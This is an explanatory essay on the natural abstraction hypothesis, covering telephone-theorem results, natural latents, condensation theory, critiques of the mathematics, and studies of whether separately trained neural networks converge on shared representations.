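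Even if the world contains redundant information, different minds may not learn the same concepts, because there might be so much of it that each mind picks out a different part. AI systems might also share human concepts only because they learned from human writing, so shared concepts alone don't show that the world contains this redundancy.

The argument for universality is that most minds need to predict similar things. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but the movement of each hair has no effect that the mouse could predict. The same would be true for an animal with quite different goals. Wentworth also expects the shared abstractions to be distinct, with few intermediate cases. Redundancy alone doesn't explain this, because a gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, but so is twice the speed plus the temperature, which people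 have no word for.

### Messages down a long line

The telephone theorem, an early result of Wentworth's, concerns a chain of variables X0, X1, X2 and so on, each of which depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The name suggests the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The information that the n-th message carries about the original, I(X0; Xn), can never increase, because no player knows more about the original than the previous message contained. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and the losses at later steps must shrink towards nothing. The loss at one step is

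I(X0; Xn) − I(X0; Xn+1) = I(X0; Xn | Xn+1).

The right side is what someone who has the later message would still learn about the original from the earlier one. When this is close to zero, the two messages give nearly the same forecast of the original,

P[X0 | Xn] ≈ P[X0 | Xn+1].

This forecast is a sufficient summary of each message for queries about X0, and it hardly changes from one message to the next far enough down the chain. Any information that lasts must therefore be in quantities that neighbouring messages agree on. For the clerks who sometimes miscopy the second of two binary digits, the first copy carries 1.53 bits about the original, the fifth 1.08 and the twentieth 1.0001, because in the long run only the information in the first digit survives.

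The telephone theorem depends on choosing a chain, which fixes what counts as far away. Wentworth later proposed a definition of redundancy that doesn't need a chain. Information is redundant if it survives many rounds of picking one variable at random and redrawing it from its probability distribution given all the others. Only information that the other variables also hold will survive. If three slips of paper carry the same digit, redrawing one always gives that digit again because the other two determine it, but a digit that appears on only one slip is soon lost. Jenner and colleagues wrote out a full proof of the telephone theorem, but could only sketch a proof that its lasting summaries are functions of what survives redrawing.

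### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell replace the chain with two observed parts of the world, X1 and X2. Alice and Bob give the same probabilities for both parts, and each uses a latent variable that fully explains the connection between them. Alice's latent L is natural if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P[X1, X2 | L] = P[X1 | L] × P[X2 | L]
redundancy: L = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

The first means that the parts are independent once L is known, and the second means that either part alone is enough to work out L.

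*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) illustrates both conditions with a list of words. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Each word is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. For a list of two words, the topic is a natural latent because either word reveals it, and someone who knows it learns nothing about one word from the other. Knowing the first word also makes the two words independent, but the first word fails the redundancy condition because the second word doesn't reveal it. A blank page meets the redundancy condition, since one can "recover" it from anything, but it doesn't explain why both words come from the same topic.

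Now suppose that Bob uses some other latent that makes the words independent. The topic must be a function of this latent. Once its value is fixed, the words are independent, so the topic inferred from the first word is independent of the topic inferred from the second. But these two topics always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither can vary. If Bob's latent left the topic at even odds, for example, the list would pair an animal with a tool half the time, which never happens.

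The redundancy condition is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use. Bob could use X1 as his latent, because once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1 alone. Bob could also use X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 alone too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. The argument must also assume that Alice's latent satisfies mediation, because otherwise a constant latent, which carries no information, would meet the guarantee.

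The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's lacks, for example if he remembers the whole first word. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so the agents have the same concept but represent it differently.

### Two batches of a thousand flips

Few real latents meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. She can usually tell the first batch's median from the second batch, but not if the bias is very close to one half. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median remain.

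A rough calculation gives the same answer. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03. About 6% of the possible biases are within 0.03 of one half, and for those the entropy of the median is close to one bit. The average over all biases is therefore about 0.06 bits.

For two parts, the theorem bounds the entropy of the redundant quantity, given the mediating one, by

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error,

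which here is about 0.12 bits. So anyone who knows the bias can predict the median with at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty left on average. Because Carol can read the median exactly from the first batch, keeping separate accounts for the two batches tightens the bound to 0.058. The true figure is about 0.041.

The median translates well but is a poor summary, because it accounts for less than one of the about 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. Recording the bias more finely would explain more of this shared information, but it would also make the record harder to determine exactly from one batch. An approximate natural latent has to keep both errors small, and some systems have no such latent.

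Exact natural latents are rare. Suppose each word on the list comes from the wrong topic 1% of the time. There is then no exact natural latent, because no informative function of the first word always equals a function of the second. A single word still determines the topic to within 0.08 bits. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) links this to two older measures in information theory. Gács–Körner common information is the most information that can be determined exactly from either variable alone, and Wyner common information is the least information a latent must carry to make the variables independent given that latent. The two measures differ for most pairs of variables. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) concludes that the framework has to rely on approximations.

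Wentworth and Lorell originally worked with a looser kind of natural latent that could contain some randomness of its own. They thought they had proved that wherever one of these exists approximately, so does one of the stricter kind described here. According to a note added to the online version of *Natural Latents*, that proof has a fatal flaw, and the question is still open.

### Notebooks at an information desk

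A single natural latent covers what all the parts have in common, but most concepts apply to only some parts of the world. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) deals with many overlapping concepts at once. Demski (2025), in a review also called *Condensation*, explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

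Ordinary compression would put everything into one short, unreadable notebook, which the clerk would have to fetch for every question. In Kirchner's example with a list of three words, the questions are what the words are. The table gives the bits fetched under four filing systems:

| Filing system | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
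| One notebook for each whole word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic filed under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In every column, the value in the last row equals the entropy of the answers, so no system can do better. The systems in the other rows make the clerk fetch something irrelevant or fetch the topic twice.

In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, and L_S is the latent that contributes to a set S of the observed variables. The score for a set of questions A is

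score(A) = sum over every S that overlaps A of H(L_S | latents for larger sets that contain S),

where H is entropy. Conditioning on the latents for larger sets reflects the fact that the clerk always has those more general notebooks to hand. A condensation is perfect if the score equals the entropy of the answers for every A.

Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables are related as follows: for any set S, the latents for S and all larger sets containing S in one condensation together determine the corresponding group in the other, and vice versa. Individual latents may still differ, since one agent may repeat in the latent for a smaller set something that is already in the latent for a larger one.

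The reason resembles the argument for natural latents. If a clerk fetches exactly as many bits as the answer to one question contains, and those bits determine the answer, then the answer must also determine the bits. The answer to any single question on a notebook's tags therefore determines the notebook's contents, which is the redundancy condition.

Natural latents are the special case with one general notebook and one specific notebook per question. Let L be a natural latent for several variables, put L in the general notebook and put what remains of each variable in its own. The score for a set A is then

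H(L) + sum over i in A of H(X_i | L) = H(L, X_A) = H(X_A).

The first equality holds because of mediation, and the second because any one variable determines L. If the natural latent is approximate, the condensation is too, and its error is at most the sum of the errors in the two conditions.

Demski warns that some data have no good condensation, even approximately, and that the rule for fetching notebooks is somewhat artificial. Shared concepts arise in the theory because it assumes that visitors ask several questions together. If they asked only one question at a time, the best system would be a separate notebook for each answer, with no shared concepts.

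### Concepts that need several examples

In a perfect condensation, a single observation must reveal every concept that applies to it. This is too strict for most purposes because, for example, one toss doesn't reveal a coin's bias. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) proposes a weaker standard, almost perfect condensation, in which any sufficiently large share of the relevant observations must approximately determine a latent. In one example, a model has several dice of unknown bias, and each observation is the sum of the rolls of two of them. Many of these sums together reveal much about each die, although any one sum reveals little.

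If two condensations meet this standard and their latents apply to clearly different sets of observations, he expects the latents to match one to one. If those sets aren't clearly different, he still expects each latent in one condensation to be nearly determined by a few latents in the other. He describes these results informally and doesn't write out the proofs.

A random walk shows why the weaker conclusion may be the best available. Suppose a walker takes 1,000 steps, each forward or back. Alice summarises the walk by recording the position after 500 steps, then after 250 and 750, and so on. Bob records it after 333 and 667 steps, then after 444 and 556. The summaries are equally good, but none of Bob's numbers corresponds to Alice's position at step 500. His positions at 444 and 556 narrow hers down to within about five steps either way, compared with about 22 for someone who knows only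 where the walk began. Eisenstat leaves open whether similar partial matches exist between different ways of coarse-graining an Ising model near its critical point.

Kirchner made a first attempt at computing condensation scores for features found in neural networks. He compared sparse autoencoders, which are trained to find features that are rarely active, with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. The sparse autoencoder also did better than principal component analysis on the openings of children's stories, and both did better than random directions.

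The result reversed when GPT-2 had to remember which of 50 words had started a list. The sparse autoencoder found features such as "the first word is gym", each active 2% of the time and carrying 0.14 bits. The principal components split the 50 words more evenly, and a feature that is active 20% of the time carries 0.72 bits. With only four features allowed, the principal components recorded more about the word. The score therefore seems to reflect how well features fit the data. Kirchner notes that he didn't test the agreement theorem, which would require comparing concepts from two separately trained systems.

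### Two particles or one pair

All these results assume a division of the world into variables, and a different division can give different concepts. Jenner and colleagues give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a point. Suppose that both are near +1 or both near −1, with small independent errors of the same size. The position of either particle reveals which side they are on, and given the side, the positions are independent, so the side is a natural latent. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. If the errors are normally distributed, these two quantities are independent, so their natural latent contains no information.

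Wentworth and Lorell make this dependence an assumption. Alice and Bob have to agree on some division into parts and make the same predictions about those parts, though they may disagree about other observations. Agents who want to communicate can also look for parts of the world that do have natural latents and use words for those. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* describes a case where the division is obvious, in which Alice and Bob watch a room through cameras in opposite corners. The contents of the room explain why their pictures match, and each can work out those contents from one camera.

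This reply seems good for agents with eyes or sensors in particular places. It is weaker for a neural network that may have learned to divide its input in a way nobody else uses. Condensation doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to supply the list of questions.

### Finitely many windows

The telephone theorem describes the limit of an infinite chain, but useful abstractions apply at ordinary distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out that information before it reaches another galaxy, so the speed wouldn't count as an abstraction in the infinite limit.

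The AI alignment researcher Nate Soares, who shares Wentworth's hope of finding concepts that any mind would use, made this objection in a 2023 review. He found that an early theorem about redundant information needed infinitely many variables. He also constructed a case in which the information shared in the infinite system wasn't the limit of the information shared in larger and larger finite ones. The theorem therefore didn't clearly apply to a concept such as "window", since there are only finitely many windows. Soares thought that Wentworth had good intuitions but had oversold his mathematics.

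Wentworth replied that their discussions took place when he was most confident about how widely his results applied, and that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend them to finite cases. He doubted that this explained the whole disagreement. His later work largely answers the technical objection, since the example of Carol's coin needs only 2,000 flips and the theorem gives the error in bits.

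Soares had another worry, which the newer theorems don't address. If the definition is loose enough to include windows, he expects it to include a huge number of other abstractions, and which of them a mind uses may depend on its design, training and goals. Jenner and colleagues similarly point out that no theorem shows that minds will converge, that natural abstractions are separate items or that they are small. Wentworth had once described the claim about small summaries as "basically proven", but Jenner and colleagues disagreed because the proofs hadn't dealt with the size of the summary. The theorems show that translation is possible if two agents meet certain conditions, but experiments are needed to find out whether real agents meet them.

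### A dictionary nobody can use

Even when one latent is a function of another, computing that function may be impossible in practice. Suppose Alice stores a list of positions, and Bob stores the same list scrambled in a way that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. The two lists contain the same information, so Alice's is a function of Bob's, as the theorem implies, but nobody could compute hers from his. Like Wentworth's first definition of abstraction, the theorem in effect assumes unlimited computing power.

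Condensation takes into account how hard information is to retrieve, but Demski notes that it still ignores how much computation is needed to use it, since the clerks can follow any instructions instantly. Jenner and colleagues mention an existing version of information theory that accounts for limits on computation, and think the results might carry over to it, possibly with important changes. Until someone does this work, "translatable" means only that a translation exists, however much computation it takes.

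### A small doubt about a channel

The theorem about natural latents requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about the two parts. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell themselves found that approximate agreement isn't enough. Their example is a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2^−50, or about one in 10^15.

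Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message, while Bob's is a blank page. Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet the two agents' predictions diverge by only about 50 bits in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence would be enough to move either agent to even odds. In larger versions of the example, the latents are closer to exactly natural and differ more from each other.

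Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix, which builds each latent by redrawing the variables, as in the earlier definition of redundancy. Alice's new latent usually contains the message but has a tiny chance of containing noise, and Bob's is the reverse. The agents still expect very different values, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what any value would imply about the channel. A similar bound holds in general, but it weakens as the number of variables grows, and Wentworth and Lorell call it mediocre.

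One reader asked whether the original behaviour was a fault, since a short scientific paper can rightly change how a researcher thinks about the whole brain. That objection seems fair. The example also depends on agents who haven't seen the channel in use. If Bob saw a single message arrive intact, the match between the sent and received messages would be about 2^1,000,000 times more likely under Alice's theory than under his own, and he would adopt her view at once. The danger is greatest for parts of the world that neither agent has observed much, where small differences in belief can hide large differences in concepts.

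### Do separately trained networks converge?

Most of the evidence on universality comes from neural networks, and by 2023 it was mixed, according to Jenner and colleagues. Different image classifiers often contained similar circuits and learned to classify examples in a similar order. But a 2014 study had found features that appeared in only one network, and a 2023 study of networks trained on group theory found different representations even when the architecture and the order of the data were the same.

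In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues showed that agreement on ordinary inputs can conceal differences between models. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the random elements of training. Every copy scored about 84% on the standard test. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence implies the other, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

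In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared model of reality. One of their tests used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each pair, they listed the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models tended to match the vision models more closely. The highest overlap was about 16%, compared with 1% by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

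Rishi Jha and colleagues reported stronger evidence in 2025, using models that turn a text into a list of numbers. They trained a translator between pairs of these models without showing it the same text in both forms. In the best cases, the translated lists had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct ones, where 1 is perfect, and the translator matched more than 8,000 shuffled texts to their counterparts without a mistake. This partly answers the worry about decoding, because a computer found a working translation between the models. However, all the models had learned from human writing, so they may have inherited their common structure from people.

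That explanation applies less well to models of molecules and materials. Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly sixty of them in 2025, including some that represent a molecule as a string of symbols and others that use the positions of its atoms. The better models agreed closely on structures like those in their training data. On very different structures, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information, and they agreed only because they had lost the relevant detail.

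Akarsh Kumar and colleagues showed in 2025 that networks with nearly identical outputs can work very differently inside. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from a website where people had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Others were produced by ordinary training to draw the same pictures. In the bred networks, changing one weight often altered a meaningful feature, such as how far a skull's mouth was open. In the trained ones, it tended to distort the picture in a disorganised way. A network that draws only one picture has little need for general concepts, so this is weaker evidence about large models.

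Work from 2026 suggests that some of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. On one common measure, centred kernel alignment, two networks with random activations score about d/(n + d), where d is the number of units in each and n is the number of test items. With 1,000 items, that is 0.09 for networks with 100 units and 0.8 for networks with 4,000. After they corrected for such effects, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but items still tended to have the same close neighbours in different networks, even when one network represented images and the other text.

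Sophia Koepke and colleagues (2026) questioned how much that agreement means. They found that the nearest neighbours in vision and language models overlapped substantially less when they searched among millions of items instead of about a thousand. In the smaller set, the nearest neighbours of a dog may simply be the other dogs, but matching neighbours among millions requires the models to agree on which of many similar dogs are closest. They also found that newer language models didn't continue the trend towards closer agreement with vision models.

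These results support convergence on broad categories much better than convergence on fine detail. They also mostly compare how networks arrange their inputs rather than how they use them. Sun and Toneva's comparison of Pythia and GPT-2 found little similarity in how the two model families work out who receives something, although both can do the task.

Two systems with much the same information can also differ in which quantities are easy to read from them. The ellipse was easy to read from some of the networks that Liu and colleagues trained on planetary orbits, and the force was easy to read from others. But because all the stars had the same mass, anyone who knew the ellipse and the planet's position on it could have calculated the force per unit of the planet's mass.
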